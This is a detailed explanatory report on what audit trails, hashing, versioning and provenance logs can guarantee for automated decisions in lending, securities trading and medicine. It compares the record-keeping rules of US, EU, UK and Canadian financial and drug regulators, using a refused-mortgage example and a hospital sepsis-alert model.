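# Audit trails for automated decisions in finance and medicine: what hashing, versioning and provenance logs can and cannot guarantee

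## What does an audit trail of an automated decision contain?

An audit trail is a chronological record of events, kept so that someone who was not there can reconstruct them later. Accountants have long kept such trails for payments and ledger entries. Banks, insurers and hospitals now use software to make or prepare decisions about people, and the audit trail for those decisions must show what data the software had, which version was running, what it produced and whether a person intervened. Regulators, courts, internal reviewers and sometimes the people affected read the trail, and they tend to do so months or years later, when something has gone wrong.

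A decision record is the entry stored for one automated decision. The audit trail is the ordered collection of these records and of any later changes to them. The operator is the firm, hospital or agency that runs the decision system, and it usually runs the log too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines the trail more broadly, to include the approvals, waivers and test results behind a model's release. This is sensible because a reviewer who learns which model was used to refuse a loan will next want to know who approved its release.

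### A refused loan and a sepsis alert

The rest of this report uses two examples. In the first, which is invented, a woman applies to a bank for a mortgage. The bank's software fetches her credit score, income and debts, uses a statistical model to estimate the risk that she will default, and applies written rules that compare the results with the bank's limits. It refuses the application in under a second.

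The second is real and widely used. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, offers a model that looks for it. By August 2025, 731 US hospitals were using the model's second version, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each health system picks its own threshold, and when a score passes it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Many hospitals also let staff mute the alerts for a time.

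These local choices complicate the record. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had tuned the model on their own past patients. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so with thresholds set that way, a score of 30 would raise an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A usable record therefore needs the local tuning, the threshold in force and whether someone had muted the alert, because "Epic Sepsis Model, version 2" alone does not identify what ran. Sepsis scoring also involves many decisions per patient, unlike the loan. The median patient at Michigan received 93 scores, and each score below the threshold was in effect a decision not to raise an alert.

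### The loan record, field by field

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a template for such records, the Decision Event Schema. It has six groups of fields, filled in below for the invented loan.

| Field group | What it holds | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Identifier and type of decision, what triggered it, each input with its source and version, a fingerprint of the active settings | Mortgage application 4417, submitted online. Credit score 641 (credit bureau, report of 3 March). Monthly income $5,400 (payslip). Monthly debt payments $2,450 (credit file plus the new mortgage) |
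| Decision logic | Model, version and output; each rule with its version and result; how the system combined them; the final output | Default model 4.2: risk 8.7%. Rule 12, version 3, refuse above 6%: match. Rule 15, version 1, refuse if debts exceed 43% of income: match, at 45%. One match is enough. Output: refuse |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that fed into the decision, and what happens if one fails | The bureau's scoring system. If it does not answer, the application waits |
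| Quality indicators | Confidence, missing or stale inputs, risk level, thresholds crossed | No inputs missing, the oldest nine days old. Risk level high. Two thresholds crossed |
| Human override | Whether a person changed the result; if so who, when, why, and the output before and after | None |
| Temporal metadata | Time, duration, sequence number, hashes, level of detail, optional signature, retention period | 12 March 2026, 14:07:31 UTC. 840 milliseconds. Record 88,213. Full detail |

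US mortgage lenders already have to report some of this to the government. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data* covers the credit score the lender relied on, the name and version of the scoring model, and up to four principal reasons for a denial. The schema has no separate field for reasons, so the bank would have to work them out from the rules that matched. Of the two rules above, only the one on debt ratio would mean much to the applicant.

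The "None" under human override doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the decision. The schema requires a name (or pseudonym), a reason, a time and both outputs when a person changes the result, but only a "no" when nobody does. That "no" could mean that a loan officer read the file closely and agreed, or that nobody opened it. Solozobov acknowledges a related gap, that the schema records the fact of human oversight but not its quality. The time a person took before overriding is at best a partial clue to that quality.

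A valid record can also contain very little. Only ten fields are compulsory, because full records of 5 to 20 kilobytes each would slow down a system that makes thousands of decisions a second. At the lowest of the three levels of detail, where a record takes an estimated 200 to 500 bytes, the loan record would show roughly that decision 4417, a mortgage decision by model and rules, came out as "refuse" at 14:07:31, with no override. It would omit the income, the risk estimate and the limit. Every record includes its level of detail, so an auditor can tell a deliberate omission from a fault.

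The sepsis alert poses a separate problem because the patient's data keep changing. A blood result that arrives at 15:10 must not be recorded as an input to the 15:00 score. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a prototype for supervising AI agents that coordinate patient care. Before an agent proposes anything, the system takes a fingerprint of the current patient data, then checks the proposal against that snapshot alone. The group has tested the design on historical hospital data, but not yet on live patients.

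### Where the pieces usually sit

Few operators have a record like the one in the table. Solozobov describes four layers that each keep their own traces:

- machine-learning tools log the model, its version and its output
- rule engines log which rules fired
- monitoring systems log the health of the servers and the movement of data
- governance documents set out what the organisation ought to record, usually without a data format for doing so

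Nothing obliges these layers to share so much as a common identifier for the decision.

Solozobov's survey found more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions, none of which covered all four layers. The closest open-source format was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine, which records the rule, its version, the input and the result. It has no place for the model's details, the origin of each input, the other systems involved, data quality, a human override or a chain of hashes. Some of the other formats fill individual gaps. For instance, an extension of the standard audit format for health records includes the model version, a confidence score and linked hashes. In the literature he examined, he found no one who had treated the boundary between systems as something to record in its own right, though a bank's trail is likely to break at the boundaries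 between the credit bureau, the model and the rules.

Solozobov judged the alternatives against a list of properties from his own framework, and unsurprisingly only his schema has them all. His figures for speed and size are estimates, and he had not yet benchmarked a working implementation. The list of what Open Policy Agent's log lacks is easier to trust, since anyone can check it against the published format.

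Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage chatbot gave a customer bad advice. Investigators need the model version, prompt templates, rollout settings and approvals, but in many current deployments these are scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, sampled 340 logging statements from 85 open-source machine-learning projects. They found that 73.2% of the statements recorded only debugging messages and other general information, 14.1% recorded training settings, and 5% recorded measures of model performance. A regulated lender presumably does better than these public GitHub projects, but the logging habits and tools are largely the same, and they mainly help engineers get the program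 to run.

One remedy is to keep everything in a single large record, as in the schema. The other is to leave the pieces where they are and link them. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) takes the second approach, keeping the evidence, the arguments and the final decision in separate documents that share a session identifier, so that one query retrieves the whole history, including every human edit. For the loan, the model server, the rule engine and the loan officer's screen would all have to record the same application number at the time. Otherwise, someone would have to match the records by hand afterwards, using names and times.

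### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies several algorithms for computing one. The best known, SHA-256, turns a word or an entire loan file into 64 hexadecimal characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The standard calls such algorithms secure because it is computationally infeasible to find two different messages with the same hash, or to find a message that matches a given hash.

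Suppose the bank computes the hash of record 88,213 on the day of the refusal, and someone later changes the income from $5,400 to $4,400. An auditor who computes the hash again will get a different result. But the auditor can detect the change only if the original hash was kept somewhere the editor could not reach, since otherwise the editor could replace the hash too. Hash chains and Merkle trees, which tie the hashes of many records together, make it harder to replace a record and its hash without being detected.

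A digital signature links a record to its signer. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software combines the hash of the record with the secret key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. If the record changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the key signed this exact text, provided the key has stayed secret. It doesn't show that the text is accurate, because a bank can also sign a false record.

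### Five properties

People who want a log to serve as evidence generally ask for five things.

*Immutability* strictly means that nobody can change a record once it exists. Operators can buy only weaker guarantees. WORM ("write once, read many") storage prevents a record from being overwritten or erased during its retention period. A tamper-evident log allows changes but lets a checker detect them. Ojewale and colleagues count either as immutability, while Wu and colleagues are more careful and promise "tamper evidence, not absolute immutability".

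*Completeness* means that every decision that should have a record has one. No single record can show this, because the refused applicant's file may be flawless while the records of forty other refusals are missing.

*Versioning* gives each state of the model, data, code and settings its own fixed identifier. These identifiers have to be fine-grained because, as with the sepsis model, two hospitals on the same release may be running different parameters and thresholds.

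*Reproducibility* means that someone can rerun the decision from its stored inputs and versions and get the same output. This requires versioning and a copy of the old model that still runs.

*Reliable timestamps* record the correct time of each event, using a source more trustworthy than a clock the operator can reset. Recording the day may be enough for a mortgage decision. In a sepsis case, the alert, the blood test and the first antibiotic may be only minutes apart, and their order can determine who was at fault.

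### Unaltered, true, right

Sellers of logging systems, and sometimes their customers, conflate the claims that a record is unaltered, that it is true, and that the decision it describes was right.

Cryptography can show whether a record has been altered. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small logging library by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events in 2,000 randomised trials, and the check caught every change. He notes that this result follows from the library's construction, and that it assumes the system recorded events faithfully. If the bank's software misread the payslip and read $6,400 as $5,400, hashing will not reveal the error, and an auditor has to check the record against the payslip.

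Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs contain enough information to replay a decision but too little to judge it. In his example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75, and it later proves fraudulent. Even if every field in the log is accurate, the investigator still has to ask whether the model scored the payment properly and whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for payments of that kind.

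Outcomes are limited evidence of whether an automated decision was sound. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and about 24 when they counted each score separately. A log could record all of those alerts accurately even though most were false. A false alert may also have been justified, because a patient can be at real risk and still stay well. With the loan, there is usually no outcome to check, because the bank never learns whether the woman it turned away would have repaid.

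### Who might falsify the log

How much protection a log needs depends on whom the reader distrusts. An outsider, such as an intruder in the bank's network, may be able to change stored records but should not hold the signing keys. If the operator keeps those keys apart from the database, signatures and hashes work fairly well against this threat.

An employee can tamper with an audit trail more easily than an outsider can. A database administrator can delete rows, a loan officer might backdate an override, and a clinician who ignored an alert has a reason to want it removed from the record. Separating duties and restricting permissions helps, because someone with a reason to alter the record is then less likely to be able to do so.

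The operator is the hardest party to guard against because it controls the storage, the keys, the clock and the checking software. Nakrani concedes that whoever controls the storage can alter a record and then recompute every later hash, leaving a log that passes inspection. Wu and colleagues see the same weakness in a hospital's own ledger, which privileged insiders could cut short or replace. They therefore require the hospital to publish the latest hash regularly to an outside witness, keep the ledger on write-once storage and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. None of these measures helps if the operator writes a false record in the first place. A hospital sued over a missed sepsis case, or a bank accused of discrimination, has more to gain from falsifying the log than any intruder does, and it is generally the party legally required to keep the log.

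## What records do financial rules require?

Financial regulators have always had to deal with firms that might falsify their own books. Mostly they tell a firm what to keep and for how long, inspect it from time to time, and penalise it if records are missing. Few of their rules require technology that would prevent or reveal changes to records. Which rules apply depends on the operator's business. The bank that refused the mortgage must follow lending rules, which focus on the file's contents. A broker whose software trades shares must follow securities rules, which cover storage in more detail.

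### The file on a refused loan

Regulation B implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. It covers nearly every business that regularly grants credit. A lender must keep a consumer's file for 25 months after telling the consumer its decision. The file consists of the application, any other recorded information the lender used to evaluate it, the notice of the decision, the reasons for a refusal, and any written complaint from the applicant that the lender broke the Act. If the bank in the example refused its applicant and notified her on 12 March 2026, it must keep her file until 12 April 2028. A bank that learns it is under investigation must keep the file until the case is over.

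The official commentary allows a lender to keep only the data it entered if it enters items from a written application into a computer and the computer decides on those items alone. This saves storage but makes errors harder to find. If a clerk mistyped the applicant's income, the lender may have discarded the form that would show the mistake.

Regulation B doesn't mention model versions either. The bank would probably have to keep the 8.7% risk estimate, as information it used in the evaluation, but the regulation doesn't require it to record that model 4.2 produced the estimate or that rule 15 was in its first version. The federal mortgage-reporting rules fill part of this gap, but they don't cover credit cards or car loans.

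### Documents about the model

Bank supervisors have separate expectations for the model itself, which they treat as a source of risk to the bank. For years the main text in the United States was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Under it, banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and document each one well enough for an outsider to understand how it works and where it fails.

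The Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with revised guidance, SR 26-2. The new text is less prescriptive and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers conventional statistical models, such as the one that estimated the applicant's risk of default. Neither version sets a retention period for records of individual decisions. Both are guidance, so a bank doesn't break the law merely by departing from them.

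Canada's Guideline E-23, from the federal banking and insurance supervisor OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions are to keep an inventory of each model's version, owner and approved uses, and to document where its data came from. They should also keep retired models for a period they choose. An investigator could learn a good deal about model 4.2 from the inventory, but it does not cover individual applications such as 4417.

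The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has long maintained that it will not write AI-specific rules, and has published examples instead. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work, industry contacts and AI testing programmes. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples concern the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyers advise firms to be ready to produce evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations under existing rules.

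In Britain the duty to keep records about a model is largely indirect, because it arises from a firm's need to defend itself. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) identifies an enforcement risk where firms cannot show that they tested, validated or oversaw a model they bought from a vendor. A contract that prevents a meaningful audit is no excuse, because in the FCA's view outsourcing doesn't transfer responsibility. A lender, for example, would need enough information from the credit bureau to explain and challenge the bureau's score.

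How much a firm should log remains unclear. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. Firms may learn what it expects through enforcement. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect tougher supervision after the FCA detected problems at more than 200 companies.

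### Brokers and Rule 17a-4

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is much more specific about storage. Its Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, so it doesn't cover the bank's mortgage decision. Broker-dealers must keep ledgers and other core accounts for six years, and order tickets, trade confirmations and business communications for three years. All of these records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

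Brokers that stored records electronically once had to use write-once, read-many (WORM) storage. The SEC added an alternative in October 2022, and brokers had to comply with the amended rule from 3 May 2023. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a firm may now use a system that allows changes if it can recreate the original record after someone modifies or deletes it.

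Suppose a clerk records an order to sell 500 shares, and a supervisor later corrects it to 5,000. With WORM storage, the first entry stays where it is and the correction becomes a second entry. Under the audit-trail alternative, the system may show only the 5,000 on screen, but behind it must keep a complete, time-stamped history. This history has to include:

- every modification or deletion of the record, or of any part of it
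- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it
- the identity of the person who did so, where there was one
- whatever else is needed to show that the record is authentic and to rebuild the original

The SEC allowed the alternative because many brokers were running a WORM archive alongside their working systems, and it lets them use one system for both purposes. WORM relies on the storage device or service to block overwrites, while the alternative relies on software to capture every change, including changes by the database administrators who maintain it. An administrator who can edit both an order and its history could defeat the alternative, and the rule doesn't require the broker to lodge a hash of the history with an outside party.

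The same amendments also ended the requirement that each broker engage a third party with access to its electronic records, which had to promise to supply them to regulators if necessary. One of the broker's own executives can now make that promise instead, if he or she can retrieve the records personally or through a specialist on staff. This is cheaper and gives fewer people access to sensitive data, but it also removes an outside party that could have produced the records if the firm was unwilling to.

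Cloud companies that hold a broker's records still have to file an undertaking with the SEC, but the amendments allow a less demanding version if the broker can access the records without the company's help. In that version, the company promises not to impede regulators who want to examine or download the records. A broker does not qualify if it needs the cloud company to decrypt the files first.

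The SEC's release adopting the amendments limits the audit-trail requirement to the final records that its rules already require brokers to keep. The requirement doesn't cover drafts and interim versions that no rule requires. If trading software scores twenty possible orders and sends one, the broker must keep a record of the order it sent, with its terms and times. The broker can generally discard the scores and the nineteen rejected orders, although these would be the best evidence of why the software chose as it did. The requirement does cover a draft that becomes another record the broker must keep, such as a message to a customer.

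The SEC plans to revisit part of this boundary. Brokers must keep communications that relate to their "business as such", and the agency's July 2026 agenda includes proposals to clarify that phrase and to change the record rule for investment advisers, which dates from 1961. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026) links both proposals to industry complaints about how much firms must retain now that staff communicate by text message. The agenda lists October 2026 as the expected date for both, but Proskauer notes that most practitioners don't consider such dates meaningful.

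*Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, from SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, would go further. It proposes a uniform three-year retention period and an end to the undertakings from storage companies, some of which refuse to sign them. Ending the undertakings would leave regulators with fewer ways to get a broker's records without going through the broker.

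Regulators have not yet added retention rules for AI. *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that securities lawyers and compliance executives on a July 2026 panel agreed that existing requirements generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, may issue guidance. It held a roundtable in September 2026 and listed guidance on AI tools among its priorities, scheduled for "Q4 2026 and following". Until then, brokers have to decide for themselves whether a prompt typed into a chatbot is a business communication or a draft.

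### A copy outside the firm

All the records described so far stay with the operator or a company it pays. The Consolidated Audit Trail instead collects records of orders in US shares and options in a central database. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators needed months to piece together what had happened from the records of many separate firms and exchanges. The SEC responded in 2012 with Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build the database.

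Brokers and exchanges report each event in an order's history, including its receipt, any routing, change or cancellation, and its execution. Reports are generally due by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day, and firms risk penalties for reports they fail to send. Rule 613 requires the database to hold the data for at least five years.

This gives regulators some protection against a dishonest operator, without any cryptography. If a broker later alters an order in its own system, the altered record will contradict the report it has already filed, as well as the exchange's report if the order was routed to one. The protection begins only when the report arrives, so a broker can still file a false one, though a report from the other firm involved may expose it. The database tracks orders, so it would not contain the nineteen candidates that the trading software rejected.

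On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Currently, 29 exchanges and associations govern the Consolidated Audit Trail database, and the industry pays for it. Under the proposal, the SEC would own and run the database with money from Congress, and firms would send substantially the same data to the SEC or its designee, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal would also limit how far firms' clocks may differ from official time.

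The SEC argues that central control would improve accountability and cost management. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, describes the plan as the end of a decentralised model. The industry now pays for the trail, and Legis1 lists SIFMA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel among those that had already backed public funding. Nasdaq and Cboe also want the exchanges to have equal access to the data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. For an investigator, the main change would be that the regulator itself holds the outside copy and relies on annual funding from Congress to maintain it.

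### Algorithmic trading in Europe

The EU's securities law, MiFID II, has rules specifically for trading algorithms. A firm that uses high-frequency techniques must store accurate, chronological records of every order it places, including cancellations, executions and quotes. A supplementary 2017 regulation, RTS 6, sets the format of these records and requires the firm to keep them for five years from the day it submitted the order.

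RTS 6 also contains one of the few explicit versioning duties in financial law. It applies to all algorithmic traders, whatever their speed. For each material change to the trading software, the firm must be able to establish who made it and when, who approved it and what it consisted of. Separately, when a firm reports a trade to the authorities, it must identify any algorithm that made the investment decision or executed the order, using an identifier unique to a set of code or a trading strategy. An investigator can therefore trace a trade to the algorithm and its history of changes. The US lending rules would not make this possible for the refused mortgage.

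A more general rule under MiFID II governs how investment firms store records. Regulators must be able to reconstruct each key stage of a transaction and see any correction and what the record contained before it. It must not be possible to manipulate or alter the record in any other way. This resembles the SEC's audit-trail alternative, which came several years later, but the EU rule applies "irrespective of the technology used" and doesn't mention WORM. Firms must decide how to prevent alteration, although none can make it strictly impossible.

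### Logs under the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals or set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category, and trading algorithms are not listed as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

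Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they are technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to helping the provider monitor it after sale, and to helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd: the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit models, so the Act doesn't expressly require the log to contain the applicant's income, the model version or the name of a loan officer who reviewed the case.

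Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change that period. Control of the logs may be split when a bank rents a scoring model that runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor may hold the log of what the model did while the bank holds the log of what its own rules did with the score, and they could delete these logs on different dates.

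Six months is short for a loan, because an applicant who begins to suspect discrimination a year after her refusal could find that the lender had lawfully deleted the log. In the United States, Regulation B would still require the lender to keep her file. The Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, but this documentation describes the system in general.

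Banks and insurers may not be able to rely on the six-month figure, however. Both articles require financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep the logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under financial services law. Supervisors already inspect this documentation, and where financial law requires it to be kept for longer, the logs presumably have to last as long. This rule doesn't set a single retention period for all lenders, and a cautious bank would keep the logs for at least as long as the credit file.

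None of this applies yet. The EU amended the timetable in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Stand-alone systems on the market before the first of these dates come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank's credit model from 2026 could therefore run for years without the logs that Article 12 describes. Resolving a dispute over whether the bank had substantially modified the model would depend on version records that this part of the Act had not required it to keep.

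Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open, and their slow progress was one reason for the delay. The two standards for logging are ISO/IEC 24970, which is international, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that builds on the international work and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the first reached the stage of a final draft and the second reached "Enquiry", when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The European standard matters more to a bank's lawyers. Once it is complete and the EU has formally adopted the reference to it, a company that follows it can claim a presumption that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act.

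### The rules against the five properties

In the table below, "None" means the rule has no express requirement of that kind for records of individual decisions, though another source may impose one on a firm.

| Rule and minimum retention | Immutability | Completeness | Versioning | Reproducibility | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4: three or six years | WORM, or originals the firm can recreate | Automatic checks on the storage process | Versions of the record, not of the model | Of the original record only | Time of each change, under the audit-trail option |
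| Consolidated Audit Trail: five years | Copy held outside the firm | Every reportable order event | None | Path of the order only | Yes |
| MiFID II, algorithmic trading: five years | Corrections visible, no other alteration | Every order, for high-frequency firms | Each material software change | Key stages of a transaction | Yes |
| Regulation B: 25 months for consumer credit | None | Listed contents of each file | None | None | None |
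| US model-risk guidance: no period | None | Inventory of models, not decisions | Documentation of models | None | None |
| Guideline E-23: no period | None | Inventory of models, not decisions | Model version in the inventory | Retired models kept for a time | None |
| FCA practice examples: no period | No new rule | No new rule | No new rule | No new rule | No new rule |
| EU AI Act: six months, or as financial law provides | None | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Events that may signal a substantial modification | None | Express only for remote biometric identification |

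None of these rules requires a firm to protect its records with hashes, hash chains or Merkle trees. Rule 17a-4 comes closest. It requires the storage system to verify automatically that it has stored records completely and accurately, and it lists signatures of an unspecified kind among the things an audit trail may need. Regulators have good reason not to name an algorithm, because the rule would become a burden as the algorithm aged. The WORM requirement had already forced brokers to maintain separate archives for years.

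A broker could use hashes for the automatic verification, but hashes alone would not be enough for the audit-trail option. A hash can reveal that someone changed the sell order from 500 shares to 5,000, but nobody can recover the 500 from the hash, so the broker also has to keep the original.

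## What records do medical rules require?

Several sets of rules govern records in medicine. Drug makers must document the batches they produce and the trials they sponsor. Hospitals must protect patient data and keep a record of each patient's care. Medical device makers keep files on their devices, but software that only advises clinicians can fall outside the device rules. A sepsis alert runs inside a hospital's health-record system, may count as a device and may be used in a clinical trial, so more than one set of rules could apply to it.

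### Drug makers and Part 11

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. In 1997 it issued Part 11 of its regulations, which sets the conditions for accepting electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. Other FDA rules, such as those on drug manufacturing, determine which records a firm must keep. The industry calls these "predicate rules".

The audit-trail requirement is section 11.10(e), which appears in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, part of the US government's online code of regulations. Suppose a laboratory technician at a drug factory enters the potency of a tablet as 94% and later changes it to 96%. The section has five elements:

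- The trail must be "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped". The software has to write the entry, so a logbook that technicians fill in by hand wouldn't do. The section sets no standard for the clock.
- The trail must record events "independently". In context this means independently of the technician, not of the firm. The drug maker can still run the server, the clock and the log.
- Whenever "operator entries and actions" create, change or erase a record, the trail must show the day and time. Merely reading a record doesn't count. The section doesn't mention the reason for a change, or even the technician's name, although other provisions on access and signatures should supply the name.
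- A change must not obscure the earlier entry, so the 94% has to remain readable.
- The firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect and copy it. For a batch of drugs, that generally means until a year after the batch expires.

This is close to the audit-trail option that the SEC gave brokers 25 years later.

After companies complained about the cost of Part 11, the FDA announced in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) that it didn't intend to enforce the specific requirements on audit trails, validation, copying and retention while it re-examined them. It also narrowed the scope of Part 11, which now covers a record only if a predicate rule requires it and the firm either keeps it electronically instead of on paper or relies on the electronic version for regulated work. The FDA expected to rewrite the regulation, but the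 audit-trail section was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

The predicate rules remain enforceable, which limits the effect of the retreat. Several of them require firms to record dates, times or the sequence of events, and some forbid changes that hide earlier entries. The FDA also advised firms to decide whether to use audit trails based on a documented risk assessment, and considered them particularly appropriate where users create, modify or delete regulated records in their normal work, as they do in most laboratories.

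For clinical trials, the FDA issued more detailed guidance in October 2024, after a first draft in 2017. Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems* (2024) says the guidance is for trial sponsors, investigators, ethics boards and the companies that run trials under contract. The FDA expects an audit trail to show each change, who made it, when and why, and expects firms to protect the trail from being modified or switched off. Section 11.10(e) is less specific. However, the FDA doesn't intend to assess hospitals' own health-record systems against Part 11, even if a trial takes data from them. Part 11 applies once the data enter the sponsor's system.

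### When a model makes the entry

In Part 11, "operator" means the person at the machine, not the firm. When the FDA issued the rule, its example of an operator's action was a command to open a valve.

Suppose instead that a camera on a filling line photographs each vial of a drug, and a model rejects any vial that seems to contain glass, without anyone typing anything. A supervisor lowers the rejection threshold, and the model rejects 300 more vials as a result. The text of section 11.10(e) supports two readings of what the audit trail must record. On a literal reading, it must include the supervisor's change but not the extra rejections. On a broader reading, starting the line is an operator's action and everything the model then writes follows from it, so the trail must include the rejections too.

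The predicate rules reduce the problem because they already require the factory to record its inspection results, but they don't expressly require it to record which version of the model produced each result. Section 11.10(k) requires an audit trail only for changes to the system's documentation, so changes to the model may be less well recorded.

FDA guidance from 2013 on trial data covers data that originate from systems and instruments as well as people, and recommends that sponsors keep a list of all authorised sources. The factory could follow this approach by giving the model its own account, so that the log attributes a rejection to "vial model 2.1" and the change of threshold to a named supervisor. If both used the supervisor's account, an investigator couldn't tell which of them had taken each action.

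A company remains responsible for a document even if its log accurately attributes the document to an AI system. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

### What ALCOA+ adds

Drug inspectors often judge records by a list of qualities known as ALCOA+. An FDA official coined the original acronym, ALCOA, in the 1990s for the first five qualities below. European regulators later added the other four. Regulators in the US and Europe use the list to explain what they expect, though it isn't a law. It overlaps only partly with the five properties that people usually want from a log.

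| Quality | For the potency test | Nearest of the five properties |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the technician | None, though versioning helps if a model made the entry |
| Legible | An inspector can read it years later | None |
| Contemporaneous | The technician recorded the result at the time | Reliable timestamps |
| Original | It is the first recording or a true copy | Immutability |
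| Accurate | The instrument really measured 94% | None |
| Complete | It includes failed and repeated tests | Completeness |
| Consistent | Dates and sequence agree across records | Reliable timestamps |
| Enduring | It lasts for the whole retention period | Immutability |
| Available | The firm can produce it on request | None |

ALCOA+ does not include reproducibility, and it covers versioning only by implication. Regulators developed the list for laboratory notebooks and instruments. A laboratory can retest a stored sample, but it is not expected to reproduce exactly what the technician did.

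ALCOA+ requires more than an accurate timestamp, however. If a technician writes a result on scrap paper at 11:00 and enters it at 17:00, a reliable timestamp will correctly show 17:00, but the entry still isn't contemporaneous.

### Drug factories in Europe

Drug makers that supply the EU must follow its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, which covers computerised systems, firms should consider, based on risk, whether a system should record changes and deletions automatically. In July 2025 the European Commission published a stricter draft of Annex 11 for consultation, along with a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI, according to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*.

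The draft Annex 11 would make audit trails standard wherever users can change important data or settings. The trail would have to show who made a change, when, and the old and new values, and the system would ask the user for a reason. The trail would have to stay switched on, and users could not edit it. But the draft mainly covers what people do to a system, so it leaves much the same gap as Part 11 when a model makes the entry. Until the EU adopts the revision, factories follow the 2011 version.

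PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would fill part of that gap. EU inspectors wrote the six-page document with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates. It covers models trained on data and used in "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such a model must be static, meaning it can't keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. A factory that kept the model and the photograph should therefore be able to reproduce a vial's rejection, though the draft does not expressly require it to keep every photograph.

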